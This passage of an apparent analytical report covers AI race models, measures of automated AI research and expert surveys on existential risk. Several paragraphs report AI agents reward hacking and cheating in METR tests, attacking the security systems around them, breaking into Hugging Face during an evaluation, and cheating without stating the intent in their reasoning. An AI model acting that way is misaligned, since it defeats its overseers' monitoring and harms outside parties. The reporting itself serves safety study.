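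Serious reward hacking also arrived earlier than Christiano expected. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating in its tests of GPT-5. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. The test let models attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests. At the time, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to Anthropic's model training on its own, so it could not yet do everything a human researcher could.

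Astra made no such attempts in the same test, which suggests that better training can reduce the problem. But *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that the version released in November again tended to pursue what an AI grader would reward rather than what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, so it is less reliable than a controlled test.

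Christiano was right that written reasoning would remain important, and developers can still learn from it. METR had another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and caught GPT-5 cheating. OpenAI relies on similar monitoring, although it warns that a model may cheat without writing that it intends to. Developers trained models end to end and also had them write out their reasoning, whereas both men seem to have assumed that one approach would make the other largely unnecessary.

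If Christiano's forecast was right, safety researchers could concentrate on judging each step an agent took. He favoured training in which an overseer rewards an action because it looks sensible, before anyone knows its result. The agent then gains less from a trick that produces a good score. His forecast also gave him less reason to worry about publishing details of agent design.

Someone who believed Habryka would have worked sooner on detecting cheating, building secure training environments and controlling agents whose reasoning could not be trusted. They would also have seen more risk in publishing designs that made agents more capable. OpenAI now spends a great deal on all three kinds of work, but it greatly strengthened its training environments only after its agents had attacked another company. Habryka had publicly described the route three years earlier, so in this case sharing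 a correct forecast was not enough to make a company prepare for it.

A safety plan that assumes AI will develop in a certain way also has to change if AI develops differently. MIRI's plan to restrict AI training by controlling chips is an example. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few, so governments can find and stop training more easily than they can control a finished model. This advantage would shrink if AI systems could do AI research, because a group with an existing model could improve its methods without a large training run.

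Barnett admits that nobody understands AI development well enough to say when it will be too late to restrict it. He recommends that governments track chips now, because doing so is a small burden compared with losing the option to restrict development later. His plan depends on knowing how developers build AI, but it doesn't require a forecast of when they will build something catastrophic.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

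Companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research, which governments could treat as a warning that dangerous systems may arrive sooner. OpenAI has reported month by month how often its models complete internal tasks of different lengths, and Google has released similar figures for a single period. Anthropic has published staff surveys and estimates of the speed-up.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 measures for companies to track. Some would show how much research AI does, including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research budget between staff and computing. If computing rose from 60 percent of that budget one year to 90 percent the next, AI might be replacing researchers. More expensive chips could also cause that increase, so one measure alone would be misleading.

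Other measures would show whether people can still oversee the work. A company would record how often it used AI for important decisions and how many mistakes in AI-generated research got past human reviewers. If both rose, the company would have a reason to slow down or assign more people to checking. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much safety research and capability research speed up, because safety could fall further behind even if both accelerate.

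Employee surveys are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the least reliable. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the wording could have influenced the responses. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated any important field.

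By autumn, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reported both figures in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The employees may have overestimated their productivity, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did when they thought AI had made them faster. But a large gain on some tasks can also produce a small gain overall. If AI does half of a project's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project speeds up by a factor of

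$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85.$$

The unchanged half might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next. The two figures could therefore be consistent, but nobody has published the breakdown of Anthropic's work needed to check. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer researchers' speed-up from how much code Anthropic produces, but some of his colleagues reject the assumptions behind his method.

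People also disagree about the cause of the acceleration. METR thought AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026, and was confident that the company had not simply increased its training computation faster than before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The cause matters to governments because growth driven by spending slows when the money or chips run out, while growth driven by AI could keep speeding itself up.

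Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the omissions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing exactly what had caused the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and make the risks worse.

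His concern is reasonable, since a proven method for speeding up research is the kind of information most likely to help a competitor. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hide it, as he acknowledged, and readers cannot tell whether a given omission protected the public or the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of their measures. Officials who received the missing evidence confidentially could judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue, without Anthropic having to show its rivals how to match it.

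## Whether shared knowledge slows or speeds a race

Anthropic withheld evidence about its faster research because rivals might have used it to speed up too. Companies can also change their behaviour just by learning how far ahead or behind they are. A company may cut its safety work to stay in front if it learns that a competitor is close, or take more care if it learns that it has a long lead.

Economists and political scientists use mathematical models to study how shared knowledge affects a race. In these models, "information" usually means knowledge of where competitors stand, such as how capable each one is or how far its newest technology has advanced. This includes a company's test scores, but not training methods or evidence about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Most of the models assume that competitors already understand the danger and that learning about a rival doesn't make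 anyone better at building AI. The models are therefore a better guide to publishing measurements than to publishing technical ideas.

### A race that the highest score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that there is no disaster, and a disaster hurts every team equally.

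How much a team will risk to win depends on its enmity towards the others. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. With an enmity of 0, it values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, so it has no reason to cut safety. With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and describes the outcome as a race to the bottom, because each company that cuts safety encourages its competitors to do the same.

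*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports, as a surprising result, that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other.

The case of two teams that know both capabilities shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage in capability, $\eta$ the enmity and $s$ the leader's safety level. The team that is behind has two options. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability $s$, and the laggard values that success at $1-\eta$, so it can expect $(1-\eta)s$. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by doing less safety work than the leader. Its own safety level must be just below $s-\Delta$, and since it values its own victory at 1, it can expect about $s-\Delta$. It will stay behind as long as

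$$(1-\eta)s \ge s-\Delta, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{\eta}.$$

The leader wants its AI to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses the highest level that satisfies this condition:

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right).$$

Suppose enmity is 0.6. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. The laggard can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose full safety and there is no disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the same formula and payoffs for this case, derived by removing luck from a more general model.

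If the lead is 0, the formula gives a safety level of 0, so two teams that know they are exactly level give up safety altogether. Public knowledge makes the race more dangerous when it shows that the teams are close and less dangerous when it shows a wide gap, so its average effect depends on how often the teams are close.

Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum, and that enmity is 0.9. If a team knows only its own capability $x$, its best choice is a safety level of $x/(1+\eta)$, up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take less care. The two-team model then gives these average probabilities of disaster:

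| Maximum capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so skill matters more in a race where the maximum capability is 3. In that race, making both capabilities public doubles the risk compared with each team knowing only its own. When teams know only their own capability, the main danger is a contest between two weak teams, which is rare if capabilities vary widely. When both capabilities are public, a contest between two strong, nearly level teams is also dangerous. But secrecy is not always safer even in this model, since public knowledge carries slightly less risk than private knowledge in the first row.

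The scenario in the first column is the safest but also the least realistic, because it requires teams not to know how capable they are.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

A better-placed team does not always make a discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore added luck to the model. If the two teams have scores of $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first team wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_1-k_2)}}.$$

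The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a lead determines who wins. At $m=0$, every competitor is equally likely to win, regardless of who leads. As $m$ grows, even a tiny lead becomes enough to win.

Luck makes the most difference to teams that know they are level. Suppose that one of them reduces its safety by a small amount $d$. Its chance of winning rises by $md/4$, and each win gained in this way is worth $\eta s$ more than letting the rival win. But in the half of races that it would have won anyway, its chance of disaster rises by $d$. The gain and the loss balance when $m\eta s/4 = 1/2$, so both teams choose

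$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{2}{m\eta}\right).$$

With an enmity of 0.9, this gives:

| Decisiveness ($m$) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety level of two equal teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 |
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No luck | 100% | 0 |

When $m$ is 2 or less, two teams that discover they are level have no reason to cut safety, because doing so would barely improve their chances of winning. Public knowledge then does little harm in a close race, and it still helps when the teams are far apart.

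As decisiveness falls, private knowledge stays dangerous for longer than public knowledge does. A weak team cannot tell whether its rival is also weak, so it cuts safety in case the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, as luck matters more, such teams respond more slowly than teams that know each other's capabilities. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public knowledge was the most dangerous condition only when decisiveness ($m$) was above about 6. Below that, private knowledge was the most dangerous, until luck mattered so much that no team took risks.

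The threshold of 6 applies only to those values, and nobody has measured how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. The amount of extra danger is also uncertain. With the same enmity and range of capabilities but no luck, the model gives a disaster probability of about 49 percent whether knowledge is public or private. In a summary of their work on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which the earlier model did not predict. They also warn readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own.

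Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build, and its spending on the project rose to 0.4 percent of the country's output in 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, because it had become much clearer what more spending would achieve.

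This suggests a drawback of sharing that their model leaves out, because it treats decisiveness as fixed. Publishing a reliable account of how AI will develop tells every competitor which investments will pay off. Scaling laws probably did this for language models. Even if nobody learns anything about a rival, the race becomes more decisive, and competitors are more tempted to cut safety for a small lead.

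The model also makes the unrealistic assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, long before anyone had won a race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both teams contribute to the risk, each had less reason to be careful, because its own safety work protected it only partly. If the two contribute equally and enmity is 0.9, teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose a safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner can cause a disaster, unless they still have reason to choose full safety. The researchers suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leading team as one way to reduce this problem.

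### What past races suggest

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

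False beliefs about a rival contributed to that race, but correcting them did not end it. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it was ahead. That race was also to produce large numbers of a known weapon, which is different from racing to invent one first.

The researchers use the space race as an example of public information intensifying a close contest. American officials had underestimated Soviet progress and had not made speed a priority. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see it, and the United States launched its own within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990 without prompting its rivals to race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. South Africa may also have avoided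 a race more because it had few capable rivals than because it kept its weapons secret.

### Two companies that can change their speed

In both models so far, the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each change their speed at any time, from 0 (paused) to 1. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, advances at a constant speed $g$ that is slower than the companies' maximum.

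There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Once it passes that level, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk lasts until safety catches up, even if they pause. Before a disaster, a company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both companies always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, a company that is behind goes at full speed until it draws level, while the leader may slow down or stop to let safety and its rival catch up. When both companies are level with each other and with safety, they advance together at speed $g$. Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead, which it may be willing to do because a rival that has caught up will help keep the technology safe.

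The outcome depends on how large the danger is. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and $r$ the rate at which the company discounts future profits. Suppose that the hazard above the safety level is a constant $\lambda$, and that the two companies start level with safety. As a multiple of its current profit, each company can expect

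$$\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda} \text{ from racing} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \text{ from pacing}.$$

Both companies prefer pacing if $\lambda$ is greater than $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. But a company that slows down alone may only lose ground. Racing by both remains stable until $\lambda$ exceeds the higher threshold of $(1-g)\alpha$.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $r=3$ and $g=0.5$, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A hazard below 0.5 leads to racing, and one above 1 rules out an outcome in which both companies race at all times. The hazard here is equivalent to a constant 0.9, so both racing and pacing are possible. Pacing is worth 0.40 to each company and racing is worth 0.345, but a leader that slows down until its rival draws level, while the rival keeps racing, gets only 0.340. So neither company has a reason to slow down first,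 even though both would do better if they both slowed down.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 becomes high enough to rule out the race. Companies gain little by running ahead of safety when it advances almost as fast as they can. But pacing may be impossible if the leader is already far beyond the safety level. The leader would have to wait so long, while still exposed to danger, that it would rather keep racing.

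The companies in this model know how large the danger is, but real companies do not. If both companies in the example above believed the hazard was 0.4, and convincing evidence then showed that it was 1.1, they would go from being certain to race to a situation in which racing could not last. Sharing evidence about danger could therefore slow a race, though Fudenberg and Koh did not study this effect. Evidence that the danger was smaller than people thought could speed a race up.

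### Capabilities hidden until release

AI companies use new models internally before announcing them, and Kokotajlo guesses that they do so for several months. Fudenberg and Koh added a similar delay to their model, in which a company can't see its rival's newest technology for a period $L$.

Two companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each keeps to speed $g$ until it sees the other go faster, then races. If each sees the other's speed only after a delay $L$, a company that breaks the arrangement can go at full speed for that long before the other finds out, gaining a lead of $(1-g)L$. Its rival cannot close that gap, because neither company can go faster than full speed.

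With the numbers from the earlier example and a constant hazard of 0.9, a company that breaks the arrangement can expect

$$\frac{1-e^{-2.4L}}{2.4}+\frac{e^{-2.4L}}{2.9}.$$

The first part is what it gets while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it gets once both are racing. For a delay of 0.25, the total is 0.377, which is less than the 0.40 it would get by continuing to pace. For a delay of 1, the total is 0.410, which is more. Breaking the arrangement becomes the better choice at a delay of about 0.61. The delays are in abstract units of time, which Fudenberg and Koh did not try to convert into months.

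Hiding capabilities makes no difference if the danger is very low or very high. If it is very low, companies will not slow down even when each can see everything the other does. If it is very high, they can slow down however long it takes each to see what the other is doing, because even racing undetected is too risky to be worth it. Between these levels, openness makes it possible for companies to slow down but does not guarantee it, since both may still race even when they can see each other perfectly.

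The model also assumes that an internal system poses no danger until the company deploys it. The Hugging Face attack shows that this is wrong for AI agents. If internal systems can cause a disaster, racing in secret is more dangerous for the company, so it may have less to gain from doing so. But the risk to everyone else also begins earlier.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting how capable a model is without revealing how it works. Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish their best internal results would also shorten it, and so might the measures of automated research that Chan and colleagues suggest, if rivals could see them soon enough. Companies could keep their technical methods private in all three cases.

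This model seems to contradict the first one, in which teams cut safety when they see that a rival is close. The models differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team decides only once, so no team can punish another later for cutting safety. AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to each other, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if a company expects its next system to give it a permanent advantage, it has little reason to fear a later response, and Armstrong and colleagues' model may describe its choice better.

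*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. With more secrecy, a rival takes longer to learn of a breakthrough, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain.

### Sharing the technical findings themselves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that sharing technical ideas can slow a race. In its main example, three racing companies have a 75 percent probability of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff. If they all followed a common rule on how much computing power to use for capability research, the takeoff would last 69 months and the probability would fall to about 6 percent. The companies would choose the same slow pace without any rule if each immediately published all its capability findings.

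Publishing everything removes the incentive to hurry because no company can get ahead. It also makes each company give more weight to the danger. A company that speeds up while findings are private advances only its own system and bears only part of the extra risk. If findings are public, its research advances everyone's systems, and it weighs all the extra risk against the benefit of arriving sooner.

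The model only weakly supports publishing real technical ideas. It uses the average of the companies' research rather than the total, so three companies that pool their discoveries advance no faster than one working alone at the same rate. This assumption excludes the speedup that worries people who want to keep ideas private. The result also requires companies to publish everything immediately, because a company that published six months late would regain a head start and a reason to race. The model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings.

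### An experiment with lagging players

None of these models shows how people behave when they compete. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to play a simple race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one moved it 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid better. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The player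 who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which was shared if players tied.

A winner then risked losing everything earned in the game. The chance of losing it was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always chooses the safe option. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins alone, has a 10 percent chance of losing the money and earns 99 units on average. A player who makes nine unsafe choices earns only 12 on average. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tiny lead decided the race, so players had a strong reason to take a small risk.

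From the second round on, players made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose safely more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another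 ($p=0.113$). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they acknowledge that the patterns do not prove what caused the choices.

All the players could see their opponent's progress and previous choices, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding this information would have made them safer. A follow-up could hide it from half the pairs. The setback also affected only the player who suffered it, unlike the shared disaster in the race models. Still, the results suggest that people may become less careful when they learn that a rival is being careless. By the same reasoning, news that a rival is being careful may help, if people believe it.

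### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the statement urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Other critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the largest companies' profits.

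Public statements like these can help if the danger lies between Fudenberg and Koh's two thresholds. In that range, both racing and pacing are possible, and each company needs a reason to expect the others to slow down. But a statement is easy to make, and a company that planned to keep racing would have good reason to make the same one.

Amodei's essay also included a commitment that outsiders could check. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic would accept independent evaluators inside the company, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. But evaluators can only support pacing if rivals learn what they find, and Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from its rivals.

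The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic that autumn was outside evidence of a fast pace at the company in the weeks after Amodei's essay, and it showed no sign of restraint. This does not mean Amodei was insincere, because a company may prefer that everyone slow down and still race as long as its rivals do.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company is to have four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

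The accord could still make development safer. In the same paper's main example, raising the share of computing power that each company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The reduction would be larger if the companies did not respond by racing faster. If they devoted the same share to safety and followed a common rule on research, the probability would be about 4 percent. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so an auditor might know that a company had sped up without its competitors finding out. The competitors could not then make their own restraint depend on the audit results.

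OpenAI's pauses in 2026 went further than a statement, but there is no public evidence that its rivals slowed down in response. The paper's model suggests that one company can achieve little alone. If one of three companies cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring.

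Governments have made even less progress on a shared limit. After a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries, but neither government has agreed to let the other's evaluators into its companies. Each side could learn through an incident channel that something had gone wrong, but not how far the other's unreleased models had advanced, which they would need to know before either could safely slow down.

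## What expert engagement with existential risk has achieved

Companies and governments could more easily agree to slow down if the people who build AI agreed about the danger. For about ten years, safety researchers have surveyed those people about existential risk, interviewed them, and argued with them. The researchers hope to get better estimates of the risk, better arguments about it, more people working on safety, and warnings that governments will believe.

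### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe its 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 (15 percent) responded. The invitation offered $50 or a donation to charity, and was vague about the subject so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

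They asked about extinction in three ways, with each version going to different people:

| What might happen | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

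Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability given for extinction from loss of control should be no higher than the probability given for extinction from AI advances in general. On average, it was 3.2 percentage points higher. With this many answers, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and the 2022 survey had a similar one. Mentioning loss of control probably helped people imagine how a catastrophe could happen.

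The wording of the question also affected the dates. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would be until machines had a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years. When they instead asked for the probability by given future years, the answers implied 34 years. They averaged the results of the two methods because they did not know which was more accurate.

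AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. About 10 percent of the people invited responded. The predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, but the predicted date for automating every occupation was 2098.

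The median answer to the general question about extinction doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Opinion probably changed less than the median did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once half of them say 10 or more. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent gave an answer of 10 percent or more, depending on the wording. In the new survey, 51 percent did across all three wordings combined.

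Critics suspected that AI Impacts had biased the results, because its researchers were worried about extinction. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created* raises the possibility that the most optimistic people did not bother to answer. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That makes a large distortion less likely, but the worried people within each group could still have been more likely to respond.

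Self-selection can have a large effect on survey answers. Organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked the audience an adapted version of the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the range of 40 to 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys.

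The surveys may also miss some of the best-informed people. AI Impacts finds participants through their publications, and the leading companies now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Companies that keep their research private thus make it harder to learn what their researchers think about the risk.

Another group used a method designed to let experts reconsider. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one with 272 experts. They thought that, without further action, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far less than extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly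 a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

The real figure would be lower because the risks overlap. Even so, the experts seem unlikely to have considered what their answers implied together. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the result as a single 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI.

### Whether people who build AI can forecast its effects

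Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting. In 2023, AI researchers estimated that AI had an even chance of proving, within 22 years, theorems that the best mathematics journals would publish. Even if Christiano exaggerated AI's progress in mathematics in October 2026, 22 years now looks much too long.

Professional forecasters have not clearly predicted AI progress better than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that by spring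 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. The superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

AI researchers know more than other people about how models work and fail. But whether an advanced system could kill everyone also depends on biology, security, politics and how quickly people react. Researchers' estimates may also depend on how the question presents small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers may be less easily influenced because they work with numbers, but nobody has repeated the test on them.

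The surveys are better evidence of disagreement than of the size of the risk. They show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, not just in a few forums.

### Whether debate brings experts closer

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested whether people with very different estimates can persuade each other. Its tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022 included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, and finally worked in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts.

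After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The discussion had done little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The superforecasters gave more weight to how rarely anything has come close to wiping out humanity. Many of the experts thought past events were a poor guide to a technology that might become more intelligent than people.

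The participants had many questions to answer and may not have studied each other's reasons closely. In 2023, the institute therefore ran a smaller project focused on AI. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about existential risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks, they read the same material, questioned experts and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

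The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times.

Misunderstanding seems to have caused little of this gap, since people in each group could explain what the other believed. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance, whether society would react in time, and which side had to prove its case. Much of their dispute was about timing, since the gap almost closed when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The concerned group put the probability of extinction or a severe fall in human wellbeing over that period at about 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at about 30 percent.

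The best short-term crux was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. The Hugging Face attack provided related evidence, though it was not an evaluation of this kind. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether real events change their minds when arguments did not.

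Debate has made some arguments more specific, even where it has not produced agreement. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that AI could wipe people out with a virus, because assembling one requires the right parts, order and temperature, and a single mistake can ruin it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a cleverer system could trick a scientist into doing the laboratory work. Xing and Larsen are now arguing about a particular step, parts of which biologists could test safely.

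### What experts know about the arguments

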